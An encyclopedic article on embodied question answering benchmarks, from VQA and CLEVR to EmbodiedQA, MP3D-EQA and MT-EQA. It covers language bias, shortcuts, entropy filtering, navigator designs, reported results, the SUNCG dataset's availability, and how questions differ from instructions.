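# Embodied question answering benchmarks: from CLEVR to EmbodiedQA, IQA and their successors

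## From questions about images to questions about places

Embodied question answering (EQA) is an artificial intelligence task in which a program, called an agent, answers a question about a building, such as which room the piano is in. The agent must perceive the building from inside, usually after moving through it. The building is usually a computer model, either drawn by designers or scanned from a real home. Das, Datta and colleagues (2017) proposed the task in *Embodied Question Answering*, under the short name EmbodiedQA. Other groups have since built many benchmarks on the idea, each with a fixed set of places and questions and a rule for scoring answers, so that different systems can be tested in the same way.

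EQA grew out of visual question answering (VQA), in which a system answers questions about a single image. The embodied benchmarks took much from VQA, including computer-generated questions and the concern that a system may answer correctly without using what it sees.

### Questions about pictures

A VQA system takes a picture and a question in ordinary language and produces a short answer. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu et al., 2015) introduced the dataset that made the task popular. Paid online workers wrote three questions about each of its 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes and 50,000 clip-art scenes. To get hard questions, the researchers told the workers to stump a "smart robot" that could already name every object in view. Ten other workers then answered each question. A system's answer earns a third of a point for each worker who gave the same answer, up to one point.

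In the same paper, a model given only the question scored 50.4%, while the best model that also received the photograph scored 57.8%. People scored 40.8% without the photograph and 83.3% with it. The problem was that seeing the photograph added only about seven points for the models, compared with more than forty for people. The model without photographs, called a blind baseline, even outscored people without photographs, presumably because it had learned which answers the workers tended to give.

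This is language bias, meaning regularities in the questions and answers that let a system guess well from the text alone. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured its strength in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". A system that always answered "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. The bias came partly from the collection method, because workers looked at the picture while writing their questions and so rarely mentioned a clock tower unless there was one.

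Goyal and colleagues tried to repair the dataset by pairing pictures. For each question, they showed workers 24 similar photographs and asked them to pick one where the question still made sense but the answer changed. The winning model from the 2016 VQA competition, trained on the old data, scored 54.2% on the paired data, down from 60.4%. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. A typical example was a question about the colour of a banana, since almost every banana in the collection is yellow.

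Common answers were also still common in both the training and the test questions, so models could still gain from guessing them. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) re-sorted the original data to prevent this, so that "white" might be the usual colour in training and "black" the usual colour in the test. The same competition winner dropped from 61.0% to 34.4%. The test is harsh because habits learned in training now mislead the model, but a system that read the colour off the picture would have lost little accuracy.

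### CLEVR and its functional programs

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) built its images and questions from scratch instead of using photographs. Its name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from onlookers. The dataset has 100,000 computer-drawn images, each with three to ten simple objects. These are cubes, spheres and cylinders, large or small, metal or rubber, in eight colours. Each image has a scene graph that records every object's attributes and position, and how the objects are placed relative to one another.

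A computer generated CLEVR's 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are distinct, from 90 question families. Each family has one template for a functional program and about four English templates that express the same program. A functional program is a chain of simple operations that a computer can run on the scene graph, and its outermost operation determines the question's type.

| Type | Example | Accuracy of a model that saw only the question |
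|---|---|---|
| Query an attribute | What colour is the thing right of the red sphere? | Close to chance (12.5% for colour) |
| Compare attributes | Is the cube the same size as the sphere? | Close to chance (50%) |
| Existence | Are there any cubes to the right of the red thing? | 60%, where chance is 50% |
| Count | How many red cubes are there? | 42% |
| Compare numbers | Are there fewer cubes than red things? | Above chance |

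An invented scene shows how a program runs. From left to right stand a small yellow metal cube, a large blue metal sphere, a small green rubber cylinder and a large red rubber sphere. The question is "What colour is the sphere left of the cylinder?" Its program, read from the inside out, is

`query_color(unique(filter_shape(sphere, relate(left, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))`

1. `scene` returns all four objects.
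2. `filter_shape` with "cylinder" keeps only the green cylinder.
3. `unique` checks that the set holds exactly one object and passes that object on.
4. `relate` with "left" returns everything to the left of the cylinder: the yellow cube and the blue sphere.
5. `filter_shape` with "sphere" keeps the blue sphere.
6. `unique` checks again that there is exactly one.
7. `query_color` returns "blue".

The answer requires no human annotation, so annotators cannot disagree about it. The program also lists the skills the question requires, in this case recognising shapes, following one spatial relation and naming a colour.

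The same machinery controls bias. If the red sphere moved to the left of the cylinder, step 6 would find two spheres and raise an error, and the generator would reject the question as ill-posed. If the red sphere were missing, the scene would have only one sphere, so the words "left of the cylinder" would be unnecessary and the generator would reject the question as degenerate. Johnson and colleagues also balanced the answers within each family by discarding candidate questions whose answers had come up too often. Knowledge from outside the image doesn't help answer the questions, because rubber cubes, unlike bananas, have no usual colour.

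Some bias remained, as the table shows. With only three to ten objects in an image, the generator could not make every count equally common. The answer to an existence question is probably "no" more often when the description is longer ("large red cube" rather than "red cube"), and a text-only model can learn this pattern.

A subtler leak is the shortcut, a way to reach the correct answer without using the ability being tested. If the red sphere in the invented scene were blue, the question would still be well-formed, since there are two spheres and the wording identifies one of them, but a system that looked at either sphere would answer "blue". Johnson and colleagues measured this by removing operations from each program for as long as the answer stayed the same, and they called what remained the effective question. Accuracy on attribute questions had no clear relation to the length of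 the full program, but it fell steadily as the effective question grew longer. The models handled long questions largely because many of them could be answered with fewer operations than the full program contained.

Program labels made other faults easy to locate. Every model in the 2016 paper scored about 50% on comparing attributes, no better than guessing, although the best of them could identify a single object's attributes well. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on cubes in four colours and cylinders in the other four, then tested them with the palettes swapped. The best model's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%. These scores don't describe current systems, but later benchmarks adopted the method of diagnosis.

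### What a fixed picture leaves out

Johnson and colleagues warned that accuracy on CLEVR was not a goal in itself, since a hand-written system built around the rules of this toy world might do well on it and be useless elsewhere. *VQA and Visual Reasoning*, a 2022 survey, similarly criticizes synthetic images in general for lacking the awkward lighting, variety of objects and ambiguity of real photographs.

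For questions about places, a more important limitation of CLEVR is that the system cannot choose its view, which is also true of ordinary photographs. CLEVR images are also complete. Every object is at least partly visible, so if no cube appears, the answer to "Is there a cube?" is "no". In a house, a view without a cube shows only that none is visible in that direction from that spot, and there may still be one in the kitchen. Das and colleagues describe the difference as one of control, because a VQA system has to answer from the view it gets, while an embodied agent can walk round an obstacle or step closer.

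### What a simulator supplies

An agent with that control needs a place to move in. *IQA* (2017), an early benchmark paper on questions in interactive rooms, rules out the real world because of cost, scale, time and reproducibility. Researchers use simulators instead.

A simulator holds a three-dimensional model of a place, with a camera at the agent's position. The agent chooses from a set of actions, such as stepping forward or turning left. The simulator checks whether a wall is in the way, moves the camera and draws the new view. This forms a closed loop, in which the agent's actions determine what it observes next. The simulator also stores annotations, such as the category and position of each object and the type of each room. These serve the same purpose as the scene graph in CLEVR, at the scale of a building. Benchmark designers use them to compute correct answers and can also use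 them in training. Das and colleagues used depth, object labels and shortest paths in training, but at test time they gave the agent only colour images from its own camera.

*A Survey of Embodied AI* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) divides simulated places into game-based and world-based scenes. Designers assemble game-based scenes from separate digital objects, so a program can easily make a drawer slide or a door swing. World-based scenes are scans of real buildings. They look more like the places where a robot would work, but a scanned fridge is part of one continuous surface and can't be opened unless someone rebuilds it as a separate object.

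House3D and AI2-THOR are both designed environments. *Building Generalizable Agents with a Realistic and Rich 3D Environment* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes House3D, which turned 45,622 house models, averaging nearly nine rooms each, into places an agent can walk through. The agent can pass freely through doorways but cannot handle anything. AI2-THOR (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017, *AI2-THOR*) began with only 120 single rooms, but its agent can open microwaves, slice bread and turn on taps. After every action, the environment returns an image and the state of each interactive object. *Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation* (2025), a survey, reports that researchers have since added 10,000 automatically generated houses.

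The annotations do not always match what a person would say about the picture. By default, AI2-THOR counts an object as visible only if it is within 1.5 metres of the agent, so it marks a cup across the room as not visible even when the cup is clear in the image.

The early standard dataset of scanned buildings was *Matterport3D* (Chang, Dai and colleagues, 2017), which covers 90 buildings. An operator set up a tripod every couple of metres, software combined the 194,400 colour-and-depth images into a model of each building, and online workers and experts labelled some 50,000 objects. *Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments with Point Cloud Perception* (2019) moved EmbodiedQA into scanned homes from Matterport3D. *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)* (Ramakrishnan, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2021) raised the number of buildings to 1,000. *Vision to Geometry* (2025) still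 uses labelled HM3D scans for a benchmark that runs in the Habitat simulator and treats each floor as a separate place so that no task involves stairs.

### "What colour is the car?"

To answer "What colour is the car?" about a photograph, a system has to find the car in the picture and name its colour. The answer is a function *f*(*q*, *x*) of the question *q* and the picture *x*, and *x* stays the same whatever the system does.

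Das and colleagues use the same question to introduce their task. The agent starts at a random spot in a House3D house, perhaps in a bedroom, with no floor plan. It sees a first view *x*₁ and takes an action, which determines the next view *x*₂, and so on until it stops after *T* views and answers with *f*(*q*, *x*₁, …, *x*_T). The correct answer still comes from a functional program in the style of CLEVR, run on the house's annotations. What has changed is everything the agent must do before *f* has anything useful to work on:

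- It has to move, because the car is probably not in view. Choosing where to go and look in order to get the information a task needs is called active perception.
- It needs some idea of where cars are kept. A car is likely to be in a garage or outdoors, so the agent should look for a door that leads out.
- It has to turn the word "car" into a route as well as into a patch of pixels.
- It may have to remember what it has already seen, so as not to search the same rooms again.
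- It has to decide when to stop, since nothing marks one view as the one that contains the answer.
- When the answer is wrong, the reason is harder to trace. The agent may have misread the question, taken the wrong door, or stood in front of the car and failed to recognise it. If the only training signal is "right" or "wrong" at the end, it covers all of those steps at once, and Das and colleagues put the number of actions behind a single counting answer in the hundreds.

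## Moving in order to see the answer

To answer "What colour is the car?", the agent has to move until the car appears, and perhaps move again, since a glimpse of the bumper through a doorway may not be enough to tell. Das and colleagues describe this active perception as the agent "controlling the pixels that it perceives".

EmbodiedQA reduces the agent's controls to four actions. At each step the agent receives one colour image from its own camera, then moves forward by up to 0.25 metres, turns left or right by 9 degrees, or stops. Once it stops or has used 100 actions, it must choose one of 172 answers (colours, rooms and objects). Walking ten metres with four right-angle turns takes 80 actions, leaving few to spare if the agent searches the wrong room.

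### Nine templates, four of them in use

The questions come from nine templates, each with its own functional program.

| Template | Example | In EQA v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | What room is the piano located in? | Yes |
| Colour | What colour is the car? | Yes |
| Colour in a room | What colour is the sofa in the living room? | Yes |
| Preposition | What is next to the bathtub in the bathroom? | Yes |
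| Existence | Is there a television in the living room? | No |
| Logical | Is there a cup and a kettle in the kitchen? | No |
| Count | How many chairs in the kitchen? | No |
| Room count | How many bedrooms in the house? | No |
| Distance | Is the sofa closer to the table than to the television in the living room? | No |

As in CLEVR, the programs exclude ambiguous questions. A location question is valid only if the house contains exactly one object of the kind asked about, and a question that names a room is valid only if the house has exactly one such room.

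Das and colleagues ran their experiments on EQA v1, the part of the dataset with the first four templates. Each of those questions has a single target object, so a computer can find the shortest path to it, which serves as a training demonstration. "How many bedrooms in the house?" has no such path, since the agent may have to look through every door and keep count. EQA v1 therefore leaves out the questions that require the most exploration and memory. Preposition questions make up only 2.9% of the dataset because most of them were too easy to guess.

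The houses come from House3D, which takes them from SUNCG, a collection of designs people made with the online tool Planner 5D. Das and colleagues kept houses that three annotators all judged realistic and that had an internal area of 300 to 800 square metres and at least one kitchen, living room, dining room and bedroom. They divided the resulting 767 houses so that no house appears in more than one part of the dataset.

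| Part | Houses | Questions | Distinct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 643 | 4,246 | 147 |
| Validation | 67 | 506 | 104 |
| Test | 57 | 529 | 105 |

So an agent can't pass the test by memorising floor plans. But the objects in the test houses also occur in the training houses, and each distinct training question occurs about 29 times on average, in different houses. A model can therefore learn the usual answer to a question, which the next step in building the dataset was meant to prevent.

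### What the entropy filter lets through

Refrigerators are almost always in kitchens, so an agent can answer "What room is the refrigerator located in?" without leaving its starting point. To remove such questions, Das and colleagues ran each question's program in every house where it applied and collected the answers. They then computed the normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread. If a question has *n* possible answers, and answer *i* is correct in a share *p*ᵢ of the houses, it is

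*H* = −(Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log *n*

The value is 1 when all answers are equally common and 0 when the answer is always the same. Das and colleagues discarded every question with a value below 0.5, as well as questions that occurred in fewer than four houses, where the estimate would be unreliable.

Suppose an object turns up in only two kinds of room. With a 90/10 split, using logarithms to base 2, the two terms are 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.137 and 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332. They add up to 0.47, so the question goes. Other splits are more lenient than the threshold might suggest:

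| Share of houses with each answer | Normalised entropy | Result | Success rate of always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 0.47 | Dropped | 90% |
| 80 / 20 | 0.72 | Kept | 80% |
| 80 / 6.7 / 6.7 / 6.7 | 0.52 | Kept | 80% |
| 75 / 25 | 0.81 | Kept | 75% |
| 50 / 50 | 1.00 | Kept | 50% |

The filter keeps a question with two possible answers unless the more common answer reaches about 89%. It removes questions whose answer is nearly certain, but leaves many that can usually be answered correctly by guessing the most common answer. For example, a question that occurs in just four houses, with the same answer in three of them, easily passes.

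### A planner and a controller

Das and colleagues built an agent with separate modules for seeing, reading, moving and answering. The movement module, PACMAN, has a planner that chooses a direction and a controller that determines how long to keep going.

Say the agent stands at one end of a hallway and the garage door is at the other. The planner is a recurrent network, meaning one that carries a memory from each decision to the next. It takes in the question, the current image and the previous action, and outputs "forward". After the agent has taken a step, the controller, a much smaller network, takes in the new image and the planner's memory and outputs 1 or 0. A 1 repeats the step. A 0 hands control back to the planner, as does reaching the limit of five controller steps. In symbols, with *h* for the planner's memory, *I* for the image, *Q* for the question, *a* for the action and *c*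 for the controller's output:

`a_t, h_t = PLNR(h_(t-1), I_t, Q, a_(t-1))`

`c = CTRL(h_t, a_t, I)`

The model splits navigation between a planner and a controller because episodes are long. If one network chose every 9-degree turn, a right angle would take ten identical decisions, and the training signal would have to pass back through all of them. The controller handles the repetition, so the planner makes fewer decisions, and fewer steps separate each one from the final answer.

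The answering module uses only the last five images before the agent stops. It weights each image by its similarity to the question, combines them and predicts an answer. If the agent sees the car and then wanders away from it for six more steps, the module no longer has an image of the car to use.

Das and colleagues released a preprint in November 2017, before the paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2018. In the preprint they called the navigator ACT, after the technique that inspired it, but the figures in the results table are the same in both versions.

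### Learning from shortest paths

Training began with imitation, in which the navigator learned to predict the next action on the shortest path from the starting point to the target, as computed by the simulator. It practised on the last ten steps before the target in the first round, the last twenty in the second, and so on for fifteen rounds. The answering module was trained separately on images along the same paths.

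The weakness of this method is that the agent never leaves the correct path during training, because the simulator moves it along that path whatever action the network predicts. At test time the agent makes mistakes, reaches places that no demonstration covered, and gives the answering module views unlike those it learned from.

Das and colleagues therefore added a round of reinforcement learning, in which the agent moves by its own choices and receives a numerical reward. They froze the answering module and adjusted only the navigator. The agent earned 5 points for stopping and answering correctly, and 0 for any other outcome. Each forward step also earned 0.005 times the reduction in distance to the target. With distance in metres, a full step straight towards the target is worth 0.00125 points, so the correct answer dominates the total and the small rewards mostly serve to guide the agent.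 There was no penalty for turning or taking longer.

### Results at three distances

Das and colleagues tested each navigator from starting points 10, 30 and 50 actions away from the target. They measured progress as the distance to the target at the start minus the distance at the end, so a negative number means the agent finished farther away. They scored answering by the mean rank of the correct answer in the agent's ranked list of 172 possible answers, where 1 is perfect.

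| Navigator | Progress from 10 / 30 / 50 actions (metres) | Mean rank from 10 / 30 / 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Last five images only | −1.44 / −1.09 / −0.31 | 3.18 / 3.56 / 3.31 |
| Last five images and question | −0.94 / −0.63 / −0.06 | 3.17 / 3.54 / 3.37 |
| Recurrent network | −1.10 / −0.74 / −0.07 | 3.35 / 3.07 / 3.55 |
| Recurrent network and question | −0.48 / −0.59 / −0.06 | 3.11 / 3.39 / 3.31 |
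| PACMAN, imitation only | 0.16 / 0.15 / 0.12 | 3.09 / 3.13 / 3.25 |
| PACMAN, fine-tuned | −1.05 / −0.52 / 0.01 | 3.13 / 2.99 / 3.22 |
| People steering the agent (some of the test questions) | 0.44 / 1.62 / 2.85 | Not applicable |
| Shortest path (oracle) | 0.85 / 2.78 / 4.86 | 3.21 / 3.21 / 3.21 |

All four simpler navigators ended farther from the target than they began, whatever the starting distance. PACMAN trained by imitation was the only learned navigator that got closer from all three starting distances, but always by less than one forward step. People starting 50 actions away got 2.85 metres closer.

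Fine-tuning made PACMAN finish farther from the target because it often failed to stop. The version trained by imitation stopped by itself in every episode, while the fine-tuned version did so in 32% of episodes at the two shorter distances and 24% at the longest. From the shorter distances, the fine-tuned version came closer to the target at some point in the episode than any other learned navigator, but then kept walking. Das and colleagues interpret this as learned exploration and suggest a small penalty for each action as a remedy.

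An agent that followed the shortest path to the target answered with a mean rank of 3.21. Strangely, five of the six learned navigators answered better than that when they started 10 actions away, and three did from 30 actions, but none did from 50. One of those five received no question and finished nearly a metre and a half farther from the target than it started.

Das and colleagues explain that the shortest path runs right up to the object, where the view may be poor or lack context. That is plausible, but another of their experiments is evidence against it. When they gave the answering module the last five images from routes that people had steered, its mean rank was 3.51, worse than the 3.26 for shortest paths. People tend to stop as soon as they can tell the answer, with the object still small in a cluttered view, and the module had trained on close-ups. If the module works better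 with close-ups, better viewpoints can't easily explain why navigators that wandered away beat the shortest path. The simpler explanation is that the answers depended only weakly on where the agent ended up. All the mean ranks for learned navigators lie between 2.99 and 3.56, and the order of the navigators changes from one distance to the next.

### Better navigation, similar answers

The paper gave no accuracy figures for EQA v1. Das, Gkioxari and colleagues (2018) reported them in *Neural Modular Control for Embodied Question Answering*, after re-running PACMAN on the public release of the dataset. Changes to the colour labels had enlarged that release to about 9,000 questions in 774 houses, so the new scores are not comparable with the original table.

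Their own agent, Neural Modular Control (NMC), replaces the planner's "forward" and "turn left" with readable goals: exit the room, find a named room, find a named object, or answer. A top-level network picks one of 64 goals, and a specialised network carries it out. To get demonstrations, the researchers cut each shortest path wherever it crossed from one room to another and labelled the pieces automatically. A path from a bedroom through a hall to a fireplace becomes "exit room, find living room, find fireplace, answer". They kept PACMAN's vision and answering modules, so any difference in scores comes from navigation.

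In *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*, Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019) instead used a single plain recurrent network as the navigator. It imitates shortest paths, with no planner, goals or reinforcement learning. To prepare the answering module for imperfect routes, they gradually mixed the navigator's own paths into that module's training.

| Agent | Progress from 10 / 30 / 50 actions (metres) | Accuracy from 10 / 30 / 50 actions |
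|---|---|---|
| PACMAN, fine-tuned | 0.10 / 0.65 / 1.51 | 50.2% / 42.3% / 40.8% |
| NMC, fine-tuned | 0.09 / 1.15 / 1.70 | 53.6% / 46.2% / 44.3% |
| Plain recurrent network | 0.23 / 1.48 / 2.36 | 52.9% / 48.0% / 47.3% |
| Plain recurrent network, calibrated | 0.19 / 1.53 / 3.39 | 52.2% / 48.9% / 48.8% |

The simple network did at least as well as the elaborate ones except in accuracy at the shortest distance, but its lead in navigation is smaller than it looks. In *Neural Modular Control*, Das and colleagues report that 50 actions correspond to 9.64 metres on average, while Wu and colleagues report 11.01 metres and copy the older agents' scores without re-running them. As a share of the starting distance, NMC covered only about 18% and the simple network about 21%.

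The calibrated agent in the last row adjusted to each test house before the test. Wu and colleagues placed five foreign objects in the house (a mailbox, a safe, shoes, a tripod and a cloth), generated questions about their colours, and had the agent imitate the shortest paths to them. They describe this as a warm-up that an ordinary user could carry out, like calibrating a camera. But the paths came from a search algorithm running inside the simulator, so the calibrated agent learned something about the test house that the standard agents had to discover.

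Calibration added a metre of progress towards the target from the longest starting distance, but only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. A model that saw only the question and never moved scored 50.3% on the same dataset, higher than every agent in the table that started 30 or 50 actions from the target. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone can't show whether an agent found its answer, and propose treating progress towards the target as equally important.

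### Scanned homes and the forward-only agent

Progress is also open to shortcuts. The evidence comes from MP3D-EQA, which Wijmans, Datta and colleagues introduced in *Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments with Point Cloud Perception*. It has 1,136 questions in 83 scanned homes, based on the location template and the two colour templates. Matterport3D has no colour labels, so five online workers chose one of 24 colours for each object, and the majority choice became its label.

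The change of houses also made the test harder. The test homes are real homes that the agent has never seen, and they can contain unfamiliar kinds of sofa or lamp, whereas in EQA v1 only the arrangement was new. The colour questions also give the agent less information, because the named object has to be unique only within its kind of room, so a home with a sofa in the living room may have another in the office.

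The original EmbodiedQA tests started an agent 30 actions from the target by placing it at a random point and moving it along the shortest path until 30 actions remained. Wijmans and colleagues reused this procedure and noticed that the agent is usually already facing the right way when it takes over. An agent that only moves forward therefore does well. It also stops, in effect, because it walks into an obstacle and stays there until its actions run out. An agent that picks actions at random does well too, because left and right turns cancel out on average and there is no action for moving backwards.

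Navigators with a memory but no camera also got close to the target. They had learned how long shortest paths tend to be, and could count their steps, stop and turn. Adding a camera left navigators farther from the target. For the memoryless ones, this was because they now avoided the obstacles that had previously stopped them.

This weakens the case for using progress toward the target as proof that an agent looks. Wijmans and colleagues proposed measuring the quality of the agent's final view, which is closer to the purpose of moving to see the answer. They compared the target's outline in the agent's last five images with a fixed rectangle near the centre of the picture, and divided the overlap by the best overlap obtainable for that object. Agents with cameras generally did better than agents without them, both on this measure and at answering questions.

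The researchers also tested which kind of visual input helps. Unlike a flat colour image, a point cloud is a set of points in space, each with a position and a colour, computed from a depth camera. Agents that received point clouds bumped into things less, while agents that received colour images ended with better views and more correct answers. Agents with both got some of each benefit. Point clouds alone did little for answering. Given the correct route on the validation homes, a point-cloud model answered 36.1% of questions correctly, compared with 46.2% for the best colour-image model and 38.3% for the best text-only model.

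Giving the navigation model the question made little difference, even though most questions name the room to go to. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that imitation learning is the cause, since a model trained only on perfect routes never learns to explore or recover from a wrong turn.

Wijmans and colleagues did fix a different flaw in imitation learning. On a path of twelve steps forward, three left turns and ten steps forward, a model that repeats the previous correct action predicts 22 of the 25 actions, or 88%. It misses the three steps where the action changes, counting the first step as a change. Wijmans and colleagues gave such steps extra weight in proportion to their rarity. In this example each would weigh 25/3, or about 8.3 times as much as an ordinary step, and in their data the factor was about 5.7. Navigation improved considerably, most of all for models with memory, but answering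 accuracy did not.

### Several targets in one question

In EQA v1 the agent can answer from its last few images because there is only one thing to find. *Multi-Target Embodied Question Answering* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced questions with more than one target. Its dataset, MT-EQA, has 19,287 questions in 588 of the EQA v1 houses. One question is whether a bedroom dresser is larger than the kitchen oven. Six question types compare the colours or sizes of two objects in the same room or in different rooms, the distances between three objects, or the sizes of two rooms.

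All the answers are "yes" or "no", so Yu and colleagues raised the entropy threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. With two possible answers, this removes any question whose more common answer is right in more than about 68% of houses. After this filtering, always answering "no" scored only 53.3%, and the best of three text-only models scored 53.7%.

Their agent turns the question into a sequence of steps, such as "go to the bathroom, find the bathtub, note its colour, find the sink, note its colour, compare". One module moves the agent, and another monitors the images and marks when the current target is in good view. Yu and colleagues call this second module a controller, although it does a different job from PACMAN's. A final module compares the stored views.

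The complete agent scored 61.5%. It answered 72.2% of the questions whose shortest route was under 25 actions, but only 54.9% of those with routes over 70 actions, barely more than always saying "no". To find out where the rest was lost, the researchers gave the agent parts of the solution:

| What the agent received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shortest route and the best view of each target | 82.9% |
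| Shortest route, with the agent choosing which views to keep | 69.8% |
| Neither | 61.5% |
| Shortest route, with one network reading all the images and no choice of views | 52.4% |

Selecting views at the wrong moments lowered accuracy by about 13 points, and making the agent find its own way lowered it by a further 8. An agent that followed the perfect route but never selected a view did no better than chance. Active perception in MT-EQA includes knowing which of the things the agent has seen are worth keeping. EQA v1 never tests this skill, because the target is always in the final images of a well-navigated episode.

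### Whether the houses can still be obtained

Running a new agent on EQA v1 requires the SUNCG houses. The setup instructions for the EmbodiedQA code, in a copy on Ecosyste.ms, still begin with downloading SUNCG. The instructions for an unrelated 2020 furniture-arranging program on DagsHub describe the dataset as no longer available and recommend another, 3D-FRONT, instead. GitHub users reported that SUNCG had gone offline and then that it had returned at a different Princeton address, and one of them pointed to a lawsuit.

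Planner 5D, the company behind the design tool, sued Princeton and Facebook in 2019, alleging that Princeton computer scientists had scraped more than 45,000 files from its software to make SUNCG (Futurism, *Finders Keepers*). The case was still open in March 2025, when a federal judge said in a tentative ruling that he intended to deny requests by Meta (Facebook's parent company) and Princeton to decide it without a trial (MLex, *US judge likely to deny summary judgment motions by Meta, Princeton*, 2025).

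Researchers surely still have old copies of SUNCG, but there appears to be no dependable official download, and using a copy carries some legal uncertainty. MT-EQA has the same problem because it uses the same houses. Switching to 3D-FRONT would not fix either benchmark, because the correct answers come from the original houses' annotations and different houses would need new questions. MP3D-EQA does not depend on SUNCG.

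## How a question differs from an instruction

An EmbodiedQA agent receives a question such as "What colour is the car?" and has to work out from those words that it should look for a garage. Many other benchmarks set in simulated homes use instructions instead, such as "go to the car" or "put the mug in the sink". Questions are harder than the simplest commands because they leave more unsaid, but on a benchmark that contains both questions and instructions, agents score at least as well on the questions.

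### What each one specifies

An instruction describes a path to follow or an end state to bring about. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Room-to-Room, a dataset of 21,567 sets of directions through the Matterport3D buildings. One set starts "Head upstairs and walk past the piano" and ends beside moose antlers on a wall. "Put the mug in the sink" describes an end state. Both kinds of instruction are checked against the state of the world. A Room-to-Room agent succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal, whatever route it took, and a simulator can check whether the mug is in the sink.

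A question describes missing information, and the benchmark checks the answer. An EmbodiedQA agent could stop in the wrong room and still give the right answer.

Francis, Kitamura and colleagues (2021) define navigation and embodied question answering (EQA) formally in *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning*. A navigation problem has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and a goal state. An EQA problem has a set of possible answers, one of them correct, instead of a goal state, and the episode ends when the agent answers.

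Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedLab*, a benchmark of simulated science experiments, also consider what the agent knows at the outset. In a simplified version of their notation:

- **Instruction:** the agent succeeds if the final state *s*_T belongs to the set *S*_goal, and the instruction specifies *S*_goal.
- **Question:** the agent succeeds if its answer equals *q*(*θ*), where *θ* stands for facts about the place that the question does not give.

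Anyone who understands the instruction "put the mug in the sink" can tell whether a given kitchen satisfies it, but judging whether "orange" is the correct answer to "What colour is the car?" also requires knowing the car's colour.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Questions*, many theories in the philosophy of language identify a question with the set of its possible answers. The entry also describes the philosopher John Searle's distinction between real questions, which request information, and exam questions, which request that the hearer display knowledge. Benchmark questions are exam questions, since the designers already have the answers. *Is the House Ready For Sleeptime* (2024) makes the related point that people who ask household robots simple questions about their own surroundings probably know the answers already.

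### Finding the place, stopping and guessing

Room-to-Room instructions average 29 words, while most questions about pictures have four to ten. Much of the extra length describes the route, which a question leaves out. But a short instruction such as "go to the car" also leaves out the route, so the agent would have to search the house just as it would to answer a question about the car. When there is a single target, as in EQA v1, "What colour is the car?" amounts to "go to the car" followed by naming its colour.

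Both tasks also require the agent to know when to stop. Anderson and colleagues call stopping a fundamental part of following an instruction. Their best agent succeeded in 20.4% of test episodes, and would have succeeded in 26.6% if it had always stopped at the point on its route closest to the goal. An instruction describes the stopping place, so the agent only has to recognise it, whereas the amount of searching needed to answer a question can depend on the answer.

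Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2019) built this asymmetry into the training of their agents in *Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering*. Their benchmark, QAit, takes place in a text-only house, where the agent types commands such as "go south". For "Is there a raw egg in the world?", the agent earns a full bonus for stopping once it has come across an egg. If there is no egg, the bonus depends on how many of the rooms it has visited and how many containers it has opened. *Enter the Mind Palace* (2025) describes an agent that explicitly decides when to stop, by prompting a language model during the run to judge whether it has enough information and, if not, what it still needs to explore.

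Questions and instructions differ more clearly in how often guessing succeeds. On QAit's yes/no questions, random answers are right about half the time. Random actions rarely complete an instruction, although an agent that turned to a random heading and moved forward five times succeeded in 13.2% of Room-to-Room episodes. Guessing succeeds less often when a question has more possible answers. On QAit's location questions, the random agent picked from all the object names in the game and was right only 2.7% of the time.

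Even when an agent's success is not accidental, it may not show that the agent understood the instruction. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboFollow* that if a scene allows only one sensible task, a robot can carry it out while barely using the words. They measure this with scene entropy, the uncertainty about the task for someone who sees the starting scene but not the instruction. In LIBERO, an established set of robot tasks, scene entropy is 0.88 bits, equivalent to a choice between fewer than two equally likely tasks. Guo and colleagues designed RoboFollow to reach 3.78 bits, or about 14 tasks. EQA v1's entropy filter serves a corresponding purpose for questions, and the IQA researchers ran a related check by hiding the question from their agent's planner.

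RoboFollow's results suggest that ignoring the instruction is a real problem. In its tests of spatial relations, a robot-control model called π0 picked the right target 98.2% of the time when the layout matched the model's training, but 0% of the time when the researchers swapped the objects' positions and kept the instruction the same.

### The argument that questions test more

Das and colleagues remark that the commands in earlier work are low-level and "more closely relate to actions" than their questions. Spelled out in full, the argument that questions test more would go like this:

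1. A command such as "go to X" names an action and its target.
2. A question names only the missing fact, so the agent has to choose the actions and work out which places and objects matter.
3. Making those choices takes skills that following a command does not, such as knowing where people keep cars and when a search is complete.
4. Both tasks need everything else equally, including understanding the words, recognising objects and moving around.
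5. So a question tests everything that an instruction tests, and more.

Premise 1 fits the commands Das and colleagues had in mind, like "go to X" and "pick up X" in game-like worlds of one or two rooms, but it doesn't fit every instruction. Premise 4 fails when the instruction involves handling objects, since an EmbodiedQA agent can only move and look. The conclusion also assumes, though the list doesn't say so, that an agent with the right answer has done the work of finding it. The text-only model's success on EQA v1 makes that assumption unsafe for that dataset.

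Premise 2 holds to very different degrees, as four examples show.

The question "Is there an apple in the fridge?" names the place to look, so it leaves the agent little more to work out than the instruction "open the fridge" would, though the agent must also recognise an apple. If the answers are balanced between yes and no, an agent that never goes near the fridge still has an even chance of being right, but it can't carry out the instruction without opening the fridge.

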